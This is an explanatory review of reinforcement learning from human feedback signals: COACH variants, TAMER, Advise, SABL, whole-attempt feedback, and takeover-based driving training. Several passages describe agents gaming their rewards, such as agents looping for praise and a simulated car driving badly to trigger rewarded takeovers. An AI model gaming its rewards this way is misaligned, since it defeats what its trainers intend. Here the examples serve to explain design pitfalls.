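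TAMER responds this way because it treats the signal as a measurement. Suppose it predicts a judgement of 4 for staying and 3 for moving forward. With a learning rate of 0.5, a single press worth 1 lowers the prediction for staying to 2.5, and moving forward now has the higher score. This is the right response if the coach meant that staying was worth only 1, but not if the coach is satisfied and letting praise fade. Under COACH, any positive signal makes the action more likely.

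The TurtleBot results are only a demonstration. The trainer knew how COACH worked and used the strategies it was designed for, and the researchers report no success rates or repeated trials. The robot also used a variant of the update that changes the action preferences directly instead of following the policy gradient, so the convergence proof does not strictly apply.

### Deep COACH

COACH depended on image features that the researchers had built for one ball and one cylinder. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) replaced these features with a neural network that worked from raw images of the video game Minecraft. Before coaching began, they trained most of the network to compress and reconstruct 10,000 images gathered during random movement, then fixed that part so that the coach's signals only had to train the last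 few layers.

Whenever the trainer gave a signal, the program stored up to ten preceding steps and reused these sequences in later updates. Arumugam and colleagues also added an entropy term, which keeps the action probabilities close together, so that a few signals are enough to change which action is most likely. They worried that people would give up on an agent that did not visibly respond. For the same reason, the agent always took its most likely action, although the theory calls for random sampling. Trainers would find a random mixture of actions hard to judge.

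Two of the researchers trained the agent in a square room with a gold block in the middle. In one task it had to reach the block, and in the other it had to keep walking clockwise around the edge of the room. Each task took 10 to 15 minutes and fewer than 100 signals, with the game slowed to a fifth of its normal speed.

A reward function for the walking task would be easy to get wrong. Arumugam and colleagues point out that an agent rewarded at each corner and penalised for crossing the middle would learn to stay in one corner and collect the reward repeatedly. With coaching, Deep COACH learned to circle the room, although it occasionally cut across the middle for a while before recovering. Deep TAMER also circled the room but stopped often, and in some trials it forgot what it had learned and did not recover. Both methods learned to reach the gold block reliably.

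The original COACH, given the same compressed images, failed at both tasks. It sometimes favoured one action so strongly that no amount of feedback could change it. The update rule helps explain this. In the left-or-right example, a "bad" changes the preferences in proportion to the probability of the other action. When the robot turns left 99 per cent of the time, a "bad" after a left turn has only a fiftieth of the effect it had at 50 per cent. A coach who keeps praising a good habit therefore makes that habit hard to correct later. The entropy term in Deep COACH reduces this problem.

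Stored feedback can become outdated if a coach's judgement depends on what the robot was doing at the time. In the example with values of 0, 5 and 10, a stored "good" for the middle action is wrong once the robot has learned the best one. Deep COACH gives less weight to stored actions that have become less likely, but it does not change the sign of the feedback. *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) describes the same problem in D-COACH, a different method in which a person corrects the robot's movements. D-COACH keeps only recent corrections because old ones can push the policy in the wrong direction.

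Arumugam and colleagues also counted the feedback signals. The trainers gave mostly negative feedback at first and less feedback of any kind as the agent improved, which the researchers took as a sign that the feedback depended on the policy. But the trainers knew the theory, and they also gave less feedback to Deep TAMER over time.

### Do people's signals follow the advantage?

*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) provides evidence against an exact match. The study tested whether people use rewards as something for the learner to collect or as a sign that an action is correct. In three sets of experiments, participants rated the individual actions of virtual dogs, trained a dog programmed to improve, and taught real learning algorithms. They strongly tended to use feedback as a sign, and their rewards created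 loops like those Knox and Stone had found in human feedback.

Exact advantage feedback for a fixed policy would not reward such a loop unless looping was better than the dog's usual behaviour. People's feedback therefore seems to differ from the advantage in a way that matters to any algorithm that adds up their signals. But the 2017 experiment can't be explained by people simply judging each action "correct" or "incorrect". The step to the left was equally far from the ideal route in all three groups, yet people rated it higher when the dog had behaved badly before.

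Wang, Trimbach and colleagues (2020), in *Teaching a Robot Tasks of Arbitrary Complexity via Human Feedback*, found another sign that people reward progress. They told participants to praise a simulated robot only if its last move was consistent with the task. For the task "start at the fridge and stay there", some people praised the robot for approaching the fridge from elsewhere, which made the learning algorithm fail. A method based on improvement could have used that praise.

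Across their training sessions, 4,739 of 14,505 signals (32.7 per cent) were wrong by the researchers' definition of the tasks. If errors at this rate were random, the average signal would keep its direction but shrink to about 35 per cent of its size, which would slow COACH's learning without pushing it towards the wrong behaviour. But praise for approaching the fridge is not random, because people give it for a reason and will probably give it again. In simulations with programmed trainers, neither COACH nor TAMER learned any of five more complicated missions, such as patrolling between a table and a fridge, even though Wang and colleagues had included the order of visits in the robot's state.

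Later research on choices between recorded clips supports a different kind of advantage. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) tested whether people prefer the clip with the higher total reward or the clip with less regret, meaning that its decisions are closer to the best possible ones. Regret matched people's choices better. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) gives an example in which two clips both have a total reward of −2, but a person would probably prefer the one that shows the best behaviour available. According to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), total reward and regret predict the same choices when actions have predictable effects and both clips start in the same state and run to the end of the task.

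Regret compares an action with the best policy, while COACH compares it with the robot's current one. Under regret, the action worth 5 always scores −5, even when a beginner takes it for the first time. Regret would explain why people gave negative ratings to both the alright and the good dog, but not why they rated the step higher after seeing a bad dog. People choosing between recordings have no learner to encourage, so they may use a stricter standard than a coach would.

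MacGlashan and colleagues suggested studying what trainers believe the learner's policy is and how far that belief differs from the actual policy. In a task with a known reward, researchers could calculate each action's advantage as the robot learns and compare it with the trainer's ratings.

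## What a yes-or-no signal can teach

When a coach presses "good", the robot receives one bit, and its algorithm needs a built-in assumption about what that bit means. Shah, Halpern and colleagues consider three possibilities in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*. The signal may be the reward for that step, or it may indicate whether the robot took the action the coach wanted, or whether it did better than usual, which is the interpretation used in COACH.

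These meanings conflict even when the coach makes no mistakes. In the earlier example, a robot has three actions worth 0, 5 and 10. If all the reward comes later, the step itself earns nothing.

| What the robot does | Reward for the step | Agreement with the coach's choice | Improvement on usual behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the middle action, but usually takes the worst | 0 | 0 | +5 |
| Takes the middle action, but usually takes the best | 0 | 0 | −5 |
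| Takes the best action, as always | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A designer does not know beforehand which of the three meanings a person will intend, so Shah and colleagues looked for an algorithm that learns from all of them.

### E-COACH

Their algorithm, E-COACH (Episodic COACH), makes two changes to COACH. At step *t* of an attempt it calculates

*e* ← *e* + ∇π(*s*, *a*) / π(*s*, *a*),

θ ← θ + αγᵗ*f e*.

The trace *e* starts at zero in each attempt and does not decay during it, so each signal *f* applies to all the actions taken so far. The factor γᵗ, which COACH lacks, gives later signals less weight.

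Suppose γ = 0.9 and the robot receives a single reward of 1 after its third action. Steps are counted from zero, so the third action is step 2, and all three actions receive a credit of 0.9² = 0.81. For the first action, 0.81 is the discounted value of a reward two steps later. The third action earned the full reward, but the discounted objective gives less weight to later decisions, and the weight for step 2 is 0.81. Averaged over many attempts, updates weighted by these credits point in the direction that most increases the expected discounted reward.

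Shah and colleagues conclude that E-COACH converges when the coach's signals are the task's rewards and the coach gives them consistently. The algorithm may stop at a local optimum or at a saddle point, where very small changes to the policy bring almost no gain even though the policy is not a local best. Their calculation treats the policy as fixed during each attempt, but the algorithm adjusts it at every step, so the calculation is accurate only when the adjustments are small.

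With an unfading trace, an early action also gets credit for how well the robot performs later. If the signals are advantages, this extra credit averages zero, because an advantage measures each action against the robot's own average. On average, only the action's own advantage is left.

This cancellation depends on the size of each advantage, which a yes-or-no signal does not provide. For example, a robot in some room might take an action worth 10 one time in ten and an action worth 0 otherwise. The room's value is then 1, so the advantages are +9 and −1, and they average zero. If the coach can only send +1 for better than usual and −1 for worse, the average is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. E-COACH then penalizes every action that led into the room, and the robot may learn to avoid a room where it only needed more practice.

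For right-or-wrong signals, Shah and colleagues assume that the coach has one fixed policy in mind, with a single correct action in each state, and sends 1 when the robot's action matches it and 0 otherwise. A robot that always matches collects 1 + γ + γ² + …, and each mismatch removes a term, so the policy that earns the most approval is the one the coach wants. They also prove that a robot whose action probabilities differ from the ideal ones by δ loses at most *W*δ of the task's true reward, where *W* is the largest possible size of the total reward, positive or negative. With *W* = 10 and δ = 0.05, the robot loses at most 0.5. The theorem assumes that E-COACH gets this close, but convergence to a local optimum does not guarantee it.

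### Whether COACH needs discounting

Shah and colleagues use a small example to show why COACH can fail without the factor γᵗ. A robot can go left for a reward of 4 and then 10, or right for an immediate reward of 10. Going left is worth 4 + 10γ and going right is worth 10, so left is better only when γ is above 0.6. If the task has γ = 0.5, left is worth 9 and the robot should go right. A learner that ignores discounting compares 14 with 10 and goes left.

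COACH does this only if its trace does not fade. With a fading trace, the later reward is multiplied by λ before it is credited to the first action, so going left gets a credit of 4 + 10λ. If λ is 0.5, that credit is 9, and COACH goes right. As Shah and colleagues point out, λ still can't reproduce the other effect of discounting, which is giving early states more weight than late ones.

When the signals mean right or wrong, the coach's policy collects the most approval whatever γ is, and also without discounting if attempts have a fixed length. A robot that departs from that policy at step *k* loses γᵏ of approval and cannot recover it, because no later step gives more than 1. Shah and colleagues also claim, for the same reason, that COACH converges to a poor policy with such signals, but that reason does not apply here. They did not include COACH in their experiment, and MacGlashan and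 colleagues had found that it learned well from a program that rewarded every correct action.

Discounting could still matter if the robot's policy cannot match the coach's everywhere. Suppose one adjustable number controls the robot's turn at two junctions, and the coach wants opposite turns, so the robot has to get one wrong. E-COACH gives more weight to the earlier junction, while COACH can weight them equally.

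Both algorithms have a more serious problem. The proof adds up approval over an endless series of steps, but many tasks end at the goal, and in those tasks the praise loops that TAMER was designed to avoid can return. If each right step earns 1 and each wrong step earns 0, the robot collects more approval by stepping away from the goal and back for ever than by finishing whenever γ exceeds about 0.618. Sending −1 for a wrong step removes the gain from this loop, but not from every loop. In the chain of 20 states, for example, a deliberate mistake in the last state loses the robot one point but lets it collect approval for another 19 steps.

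Shah and colleagues tested E-COACH, TAMER and Q-learning on a 10-by-10 grid, with ten runs of 150 attempts for each learner. E-COACH and Q-learning did well with all three kinds of signal. TAMER did well when the signals meant right or wrong and had difficulty with advantages. It did badly with rewards because it ignores what comes later. Shah and colleagues note that human coaches do not typically signal the reward of a single step, so this failure may matter little with them.

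Q-learning's success with right-or-wrong signals is surprising because it had looped instead of finishing in MacGlashan and colleagues' grid. A different discount factor or rule for ending attempts could explain the difference, so the new result does not show that Q-learning is safe with such signals in general.

### Coaches who are sometimes wrong

The loops disappear if the algorithm uses the signal as evidence about which action is right instead of adding it to a total. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues do this in *Policy Shaping* (2013) with an algorithm called Advise. They assume each signal is correct with probability *C*, independently of the others.

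Before any signals, suppose an action is equally likely to be right or wrong. If it is right, each approval has probability *C* and each disapproval 1 − *C*. If it is wrong, these probabilities swap. An approval therefore multiplies the odds that the action is right by *C*/(1 − *C*), and a disapproval divides them by the same amount. Only the difference between the two counts matters. If an action has Δ more approvals than disapprovals, the probability that it is right is

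*C*^Δ / (*C*^Δ + (1 − *C*)^Δ).

If the coach is right 80 per cent of the time (*C* = 0.8), a lead of one approval gives a probability of 0.8 that the action is right, a lead of two gives 0.94 and a lead of three gives about 0.985. An action that is right takes five signals on average to reach a lead of three. If the coach is right only 55 per cent of the time, the robot needs a lead of 21 for the same confidence, which takes about 210 signals.

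A coach who is usually wrong can be just as useful as one who is usually right. With *C* = 0.2, three more disapprovals than approvals also give 0.985. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021) found in simulations that coaches taught better the further their *C* was from 0.5, in either direction, as long as the algorithm estimated *C* while it learned. When the algorithm instead assumed a fixed *C* of 0.8, it performed much worse if that value was wrong.

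If only one action in each state can be right, approval for one counts against the others. Suppose three actions have leads of 2, 0 and −1. With *C* = 0.8, their probabilities of being right are about 0.93, 0.06 and 0.01, so the second action gets a low probability even though it has had no net criticism. Advise multiplies these probabilities by those from the robot's own experience with the task's reward, then rescales the products to add up to 1. If the robot's experience gives probabilities of 0.7 for going right and 0.3 for going left, and the coach's signals give 0.2 and 0.8, the products are 0.14 and 0.24, and the robot goes left 63 per cent of the time.

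Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger with a simulated coach, and compared it with three methods that first turn the signals into numerical rewards. With a perfect coach in Frogger, Advise scored 0.45 and the best of the other methods scored 0.16, on a scale where 0 is the performance of an uncoached learner. When the coach was right 55 per cent of the time, Advise did about as well in Pac-Man as the uncoached learner, and the other three methods did worse. The method that added the signals to the game's reward could also leave the learner stuck in loops.

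Griffith and colleagues gave Advise the correct value of *C* in these comparisons, but a robot with a human coach would have to estimate it. When the true value was 0.8 and the algorithm assumed 0.55, the coaching had almost no effect. Assuming 1.0 sped up learning in both games, although they warn that overestimating *C* can produce a bad policy when feedback is rare. With *C* = 1, a single mistaken approval makes the robot certain that a wrong action is right.

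The assumption that a teacher's errors are independent is harder to justify than the value of *C*. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), Cederborg, Grover and colleagues acknowledge that somebody who misjudges an action once may be more likely to misjudge it again. With *C* = 0.8, a robot that assumes independence would be 98.5 per cent sure that an action is right after three mistaken approvals.

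In a test of Advise that assumed *C* = 0.7, 26 people judged recorded games of Pac-Man. On the harder of two boards, the average score over 1,000 games of learning was 354 without a coach, 372 with a simulated coach and 413 with people. The simulated coach marked every way of winning except one as wrong. Human coaching probably led to higher scores because people could recognise several good strategies. The result also counts against the E-COACH proof's assumption that a coach has only one correct action in mind for each state.

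### What silence means

The people in this experiment gave no signal 30 per cent of the time. COACH and TAMER don't change the policy when the coach is silent, but a robot that knows the coach's habits can learn from silence. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, give the example of dog trainers who often give treats and rarely punish. If such a trainer withholds a treat, the dog has probably done something wrong.

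In 125 of 227 training sessions, people usually responded to correct actions but not to incorrect ones. In 93 they usually responded to both, in six they responded mainly to mistakes, and in three they rarely responded at all.

Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, describe these habits with three numbers. The coach misjudges an action with probability ε, stays silent after an action that seems right with probability μ⁺, and stays silent after one that seems wrong with probability μ⁻. The probability of silence is then

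(1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻ after a right action,

εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻ after a wrong action.

A coach who mostly praises might have ε = 0.05, μ⁺ = 0.1 and μ⁻ = 0.9. The formulas then give a probability of silence of 0.14 after a right action and 0.86 after a wrong one, so silence multiplies the odds that the action was wrong by about six. An explicit "bad" from the same coach would multiply them by 19. If μ⁺ and μ⁻ are equal, silence carries no information.

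Their algorithm SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning) uses these probabilities to find the policy that best explains the coach's responses, assuming the coach's habits are known. A version called I-SABL infers the habits during training. If the robot already knows the right action in some states from explicit signals, it can check how often the coach was silent after right and wrong actions in those states.

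To test these algorithms, people trained an animated dog to chase rats away from a cornfield. The rats came from 12 directions, and the dog had to learn which way to run for each. SABL learned all 12 correctly in 53 per cent of sessions. Two algorithms that treated the signals as numbers did so in 17 and 19 per cent. In this study SABL assumed that the coach was equally likely to be silent after right and wrong actions, so it learned nothing from silence, and the improvement must have come from treating signals as evidence. A second study showed the benefit of interpreting silence. I-SABL reached a fully correct policy in 50 per cent of sessions, and SABL in 23 per cent. Many of the coaches in that study had trained real dogs, and Loftin and colleagues think these coaches were more likely to rely on praise.

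An algorithm that makes a wrong assumption about a coach's silence can do worse than one that starts with no assumption. In a simulated grid with 192 possible tasks, SABL identified the right task in an average of 65 steps when it correctly assumed that the coach mostly praised. When it assumed that the coach was equally likely to respond to right and wrong actions, it needed 153 steps. When it assumed that the coach mostly criticised, it failed in most runs because it treated silence after each mistake as approval. I-SABL, which had to work out the coach's habit, needed 69 steps.

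Coaches who mainly criticised needed to send the fewest signals. I-SABL identified the task after about 15 explicit signals from such a coach, compared with 39 from one who responded to everything, because the critical coach had less to correct as the robot improved. Treating silence as approval would be risky on a real robot, since a coach who was not paying attention or had left the room would seem to approve of everything.

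Cederborg and colleagues' results seem to point the other way, but they cannot show what people meant by silence. Pac-Man learned faster when the algorithm treated silence as approval, even when the researchers had told people that silence would count as disapproval. But the recorded games were much better than random play, so most of the actions that people did not comment on were probably reasonable. Pac-Man also learned better when the researchers replaced all the human feedback with "good" for every recorded action than when they replaced it with "bad".

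A designer can also give the coach more buttons. In *FRESH* (2020), people can answer "not sure" when they cannot judge an action and "skip" when they think they have given enough feedback on an attempt. This takes a little more effort but makes two common reasons for silence explicit.

### One verdict for a whole attempt

A coach could also wait until the robot has finished and then judge the whole attempt. Reaction time then no longer matters, and the judgement is often easier. *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of folding a pile of clothes, where anybody can check the result but it is unclear how to score each movement. However, the robot has to work out which of its actions led to the verdict.

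*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) derives a lower bound for learning from recorded attempts, using a task in which the coach judges only the whole attempt. For example, a robot might take 20 steps, with two possible actions at each. The better action adds 0.75 to a hidden score and the worse one adds 0.25. At the end, the coach approves with a probability equal to the average score per step.

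Changing one action changes the chance of approval by 0.5/20, or 0.025. If the recorded robot acted at random, a difference this small takes about 6,400 attempts to reach two standard errors. If the coach instead judged every step, approving of better actions 75 per cent of the time and worse ones 25 per cent, the difference would be 0.5 and about 12 attempts would be enough. Doubling the number of steps would quadruple the number of attempts needed in the first case but would not change the number needed when the coach judges every step.

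Even this coach is generous, because a partly correct attempt is more likely to win approval than a bad one. If the coach approved only attempts with all 20 actions correct, approvals would be as sparse as the single reward in the chain of 20 states.

The theory of Chatterji and colleagues also depends on partial credit. Each attempt has a list of features, such as which actions the robot took in which states. The robot is given the features but not their weights. The chance of approval rises with the weighted sum of the features, following an S-shaped logistic curve from 0 to 1. The robot estimates the weights from past verdicts, then follows the policy with the highest estimated approval after adding a bonus for unfamiliar features and rarely tried actions.

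The main result is a bound on regret, the number of approvals the robot can expect to miss over *N* attempts compared with the best possible policy. With high probability, regret grows no faster than √*N*, apart from logarithmic factors, so quadrupling the number of attempts roughly halves the bound on average regret per attempt. The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, attempts of fixed length, and features and weights of limited size.

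This proves that one bit per attempt can be enough, but not that the number of attempts is feasible. The limit on regret also contains the factor *d*³√*d*, where *d* is the number of features. With 30 states, four actions and 20 steps, using one feature for each combination gives 2,400 features, and the factor is about 700 billion. This is an upper limit, so real learning could be far faster. Another factor, κ, is large when the S-curve is nearly flat, which means that a better attempt is hardly more likely to be approved. This happens when the coach calls nearly every attempt bad, as a strict coach would with a beginner.

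The best policy can also be hard to compute, because it may depend on everything the robot has done in the attempt so far. Chatterji and colleagues give an efficient version of the algorithm, but it needs stronger assumptions about the features and about how well the robot can explore, and its regret grows somewhat faster.

Coaches can compromise by judging parts of an attempt. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) divides an attempt of *H* steps into *m* segments and proves upper and lower limits on regret that depend on

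exp(*Hr*_max / 2*m*),

where *r*_max is the largest possible reward per step. For 20 steps and a maximum reward of 1, this factor is about 22,000 with one verdict, 148 with two and 12 with four. With a verdict on every step it is 1.6. Because the lower limit contains the factor too, a better algorithm cannot remove it in the worst case.

The same study found that extra segments hardly help if the coach reports the total reward for each one instead of a yes or no. A total distinguishes a good segment from a slightly better one, but a yes-or-no coach will probably approve of both. Commenting several times during an attempt is therefore well worthwhile for a coach who can only say "good" or "bad".

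*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends whole-attempt feedback to tasks with too many states to list. It gives conditions under which such feedback is statistically as good as feedback on every step, but proves a fundamental gap between the two in general.

### What one bit leaves out

A robot cannot learn how bad an action was from the signal "bad", even when the signal is prompt and correct. A coach may say "bad" both when a self-driving car scrapes the kerb and when it nearly hits a cyclist. If the car later has to choose between the two, it has no reason, based on these signals, to prefer scraping the kerb.

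Pressing the button several times solves this only if the algorithm interprets the presses as the coach intends. Under COACH, three quick presses add up to a stronger signal. Advise would count them as three separate pieces of evidence, so with *C* = 0.8 the robot would become 98.5 per cent sure that the action was wrong but learn nothing about how serious the mistake was. SABL would ignore the first two presses because it uses only the last signal for each action, which lets coaches correct a slip.

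A yes-or-no signal also leaves out the reason for the judgment. If a car changes lanes in the rain, close to a cyclist and without indicating, "bad" could refer to any of these, so the robot has to guess which other situations the criticism applies to. Five yes-or-no answers can identify one reason among 32 if each situation is chosen so that the answer halves the remaining possibilities, but a coach can only judge what the robot happens to do.

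Finally, "bad" does not tell the robot what to do instead. If there are only two actions, the robot can switch to the other one, but a robot arm with seven joints, each of which can move forward, move back or stay still, has 3⁷ = 2,187 possible actions. If only one is right and the robot never repeats a mistake, it receives "bad" 1,093 times on average before it finds the right action for a single state. Real learners need fewer attempts when similar movements have similar results. A single correction, which Najar and Chetouani call "corrective feedback", could replace all those signals, but the coach would have to know the right movement rather than just recognise it.

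## Driving and search tasks taught by people

Most adults who can tell good driving from bad can also drive, so they can teach a car either by judging its driving or by taking the wheel to show the right movement. Researchers have tried both, mostly on simulated cars.

### An hour of labelled road

Hilleli and El-Yaniv (2016), in *Deep Learning of Robotic Tasks without a Simulator*, used good and bad labels to teach a car in the racing game Assetto Corsa to stay in the second lane from the right on a four-lane road. The program received two screen images taken half a second apart and could steer left, steer right or do nothing. A separate controller held the speed at 50 kilometres per hour, and the road had no other traffic. The researchers had no access to the game's internal data, so they could not write a reward based on the car's distance from the edge of the lane.

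Training had four stages. First, a person drove for about two hours, and a neural network learned from some 70,000 images to press the same keys. This driver went as fast as possible and ignored the lane markings. The second stage used about 30,000 new images, roughly an hour of driving, which an instructor labelled 1 if the car was in the correct lane and −1 if it was not. A reward network *R* learned to predict the label *l* from the image *s* by reducing the average of

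[*l* − *R*(*s*)]².

It correctly classified 97 per cent of the images in a separate validation set. In the third stage, the instructor deliberately drove on and over the edges of the road, and another network learned to distinguish safe images from unsafe ones. In the fourth stage, the car practised with a form of Q-learning, with *R*(*s*) as its only reward. Whenever the safety network classified an image as unsafe, the policy from the first stage took over the steering until the danger had passed.

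The car practised for 3.5 million images, or about four days. Hilleli and El-Yaniv counted its accidents in rounds of about 25 minutes, or 15,000 images.

| How practice began | Rounds 1–3 | Rounds 4–12 | Rounds 13–39 | Rounds 40–120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From random settings | 116.6 | 104.7 | 68.5 | 41 |
| From the imitated driver | 67 | 65.3 | 68.1 | 44.5 |
| From the imitated driver, with the safety network | 47 | 46.1 | 36.1 | 23.3 |

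These are averages per round, and over all 120 rounds they add up to about 6,500, 6,200 and 3,400 accidents respectively. By the end, the two cars that started from the imitated driver could complete the track without an accident, but no instructor could let a real car learn this way.

When Hilleli and El-Yaniv trained the reward network on only a fifth of the labels, its accuracy at predicting labels fell to 66 per cent, and a car trained with it drove worse.

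The researchers measured good driving by the reward network's score, which makes the success harder to interpret. If the network had wrongly given high scores to some stretch of road, driving there would also have raised the car's score. The trained car scored higher than the driver that had learned by imitation, which averaged −0.45. If every image had counted as exactly 1 or −1, that driver would have been in the correct lane only about 27 per cent of the time, as expected, because its teacher had ignored the lanes. The comparison shows that the trained car learned a new rule from the labels, but not that it drove better than a person.

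The reward function also rewards the car for being in the lane, not for making progress. If the speed controller had not kept the car moving, it could have parked in the correct lane and received a reward of 1 per image indefinitely. The instructor was also not yet fully coaching the car. In the general scheme, the instructor judges the robot's own driving, but in this early test the labels came from recordings of a human driver, so nobody responded to the mistakes the car made while practising.

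Later researchers asked people to judge the machine's behaviour. *PORF-DDPG* describes a driving system whose reward network improves step by step as people roughly evaluate its accuracy, and reports experiments in virtual and real environments. Fox and Ludvig (2024), in *Assimilating human feedback from autonomous vehicle interaction in reinforcement learning models*, collected judgements from 124 people on how a simulated car behaved at a pedestrian crossing. They repeatedly adapted the reward to these judgements and found a strong improvement at first.

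### Learning from takeovers

When a supervisor takes the steering wheel to stop a mistake, the car gets both a signal that its own action was bad and an example of a better one. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025) turn both into values in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, using a method they first presented at a conference in 2023.

The supervisor holds down a button to take over. At every step of the takeover, the program records the person's action, *a*ₕ, and the action that the car would have taken, *a*ₙ. Only the person's action reaches the wheels. The program then adjusts its *Q* estimates to reduce

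[*Q*(*s*, *a*ₕ) − 1]² + [*Q*(*s*, *a*ₙ) + 1]².

When a person overrides the car's action, training moves the value of the person's action towards 1 and the value of the overridden action towards −1. The car takes the action with the highest value, so it gradually learns to do what the person did.

Most of the driving involves no takeover. For these steps the program uses ordinary Q-learning with the reward left out, which moves *Q*(*s*, *a*) towards

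γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′),

the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the car is drifting towards a parked van when the supervisor steers left. In that state, steering left has a value of 1 and going straight on has a value of −1. The action that brought the car there moves towards 0.9, and the one before it towards 0.81. Actions that lead to places far from any demonstration stay near zero, so the car tends to keep to situations in which a person has shown it what to do. When Peng and colleagues switched off this backward spread, the share of test trips that the car completed fell from 86 to 22 per cent.

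The −1 does not spread to earlier states in the same way, because the update uses only the best action in the next state. The car learns to steer left when it is close to the van, but it does not learn from the takeover to keep its distance earlier unless the network generalises from similar states.

Peng and colleagues explain why giving the car a reward of 1 for the person's action and −1 for its own does not work. Q-learning requires data on what happened after an action, and the overridden action was never carried out, so only the reward of 1 remains during takeovers. In a preliminary experiment, the car learned to drive badly all the time, because the person then took control and the car collected the reward. With γ = 0.9, an endless takeover would be worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10. Under proxy value propagation, the target for the person's action is 1 however long the takeover lasts,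 so the car gains nothing by prolonging it.

Two practical choices made a large difference. Half of each batch of training data came from takeovers, because the car's own experiences would otherwise have outnumbered the brief demonstrations. Without this balance, the car sometimes forgot how to pull away from a standstill, even after the person had shown it several times. The second choice was to have the car always take its highest-valued action, because supervisors found random variation tiring to watch and hard to correct. With random variation, people had to drive almost twice as many steps, and the car completed 20 per cent of test trips in the CARLA simulator instead of 73 per cent.

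### Fewer crashes while learning

Peng and colleagues tested the method mainly in MetaDrive, a driving simulator with traffic and obstacles. The results below are for supervisors who used a keyboard. TD3 and SAC are standard algorithms that learned from MetaDrive's reward function. HG-DAgger imitates what people do during takeovers but learns nothing from the car's own driving.

| Driver | Steps in training | Steps driven by a person | Crashes in training | Test trips completed | Crashes per test trip |
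|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy value propagation | 40,000 | 14,600 | 77 | 86% | 0.90 |
| HG-DAgger | 51,000 | 39,000 | 56 | 5% | 1.98 |
| TD3 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,740 | 70% | 0.47 |
| SAC | 1,000,000 | 0 | 2,760 | 82% | 0.73 |
| Person | – | 30,000 | 39 | 97% | 0.39 |

At ten steps per second, 40,000 steps take 67 minutes, and the person drove for about 24 of those minutes. A million steps take almost 28 hours. The supervised car therefore learned to reach its destination much sooner, and it had far fewer crashes while learning.

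The car that trained with a person did not learn to drive more safely than the two that trained without one. On test trips without a supervisor, it reached its destination more often than the car trained with TD3 but crashed about twice as often. A trip counts as completed if the car reaches its destination, even if it has hit something. The simulator counts a crash at every step with a collision, so one long scrape can count several times.

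The controls also affected the result. There were 12 crashes in training with a steering wheel, 21 with a gamepad and 76 with a keyboard, though the wheel and gamepad figures seem to come from single runs. The supervisors were five students with driving licences who had each completed at least ten practice trips with every device. Peng and colleagues simulated all the driving to avoid risks to the participants.

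They also derived a limit on how often the car does something undesirable while a person supervises it. Let κ be the share of steps on which the supervisor lets a bad action through, ε the supervisor's own error rate, and ψ the share of steps on which the supervisor is driving. The share of undesired actions is then at most

κ + εψ.

If κ = 0.01, ε = 0.02 and ψ = 0.37, the limit is 0.0174, or about one undesired action every six seconds. Most of these would not be crashes. But as the car improves and the supervisor drives less, ψ shrinks and κ accounts for nearly all of the limit, so safety depends increasingly on whether a less active supervisor keeps paying attention. The method assumes that supervisors pay attention throughout and always demonstrate good driving. Unlike COACH, it does not explicitly account for their reaction time.

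### A campus road

*From Learning to Mastery* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the method on real roads. Its version, H-DSAC, estimates the spread of possible outcomes for each action as well as the average. In MetaDrive, people drove 14,800 of 50,000 steps and the car crashed 32 times in training. It completed 83 per cent of test trips, compared with 80 per cent for proxy value propagation, but that difference is too small to mean much over three repetitions. The reduction in crashes per test trip, from 0.65 to 0.31, was clearer.

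Li and colleagues trained a real vehicle on a route through the Tianjin University campus, among pedestrians, bicycles and other vehicles. A person could take over by pressing a button, turning the wheel or using the pedals. The vehicle made 100,000 decisions at ten per second, which takes nearly three hours, although Li and colleagues report about two.

The vehicle behaved almost randomly for the first 10,000 steps and needed frequent takeovers. By 40,000 steps it could drive straight, but its speed was unsteady. Takeovers rose again at around 50,000 steps, when the researchers introduced more complex situations with pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles. By 80,000 steps it could complete the route alone. It then drove a second route it had not practised, passed a stationary vehicle and got through a busy junction.

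This is good evidence that a person can teach a real vehicle a route in an afternoon without anyone writing a reward function. Other software turned the sensor data into the vehicle's position in the lane, 240 distances to nearby objects and the next 30 checkpoints, so the vehicle did not have to learn to interpret raw sensor data. Li and colleagues report how the takeover rate changed on the real road, but not the number of collisions or near misses, or the success rate over repeated trips. Their claim of low safety costs is therefore based on the simulation.

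### Correcting the moments before a takeover

A supervisor usually takes over after the car has begun to go wrong, and the correction teaches the car little about how to drive in the seconds before or after it. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) extend the correction to the seconds after the takeover. Their program also predicts where the car will go if it keeps repeating its current action and draws this path on the supervisor's screen, so the supervisor can step in before the car is in danger.

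One takeover then also teaches the car about places it never reached. For each of the next *L* predicted states, the program records that the person's action is better than the car's. If π is the probability that the car's policy gives to an action, training raises

π(*a*ₕ) / [π(*a*ₕ) + π(*a*ₙ)]

in all of these states (in the simplest setting of the formula). If the supervisor steers left when the car is still a second away from the kerb, the car also learns to prefer left when it is half a second away.

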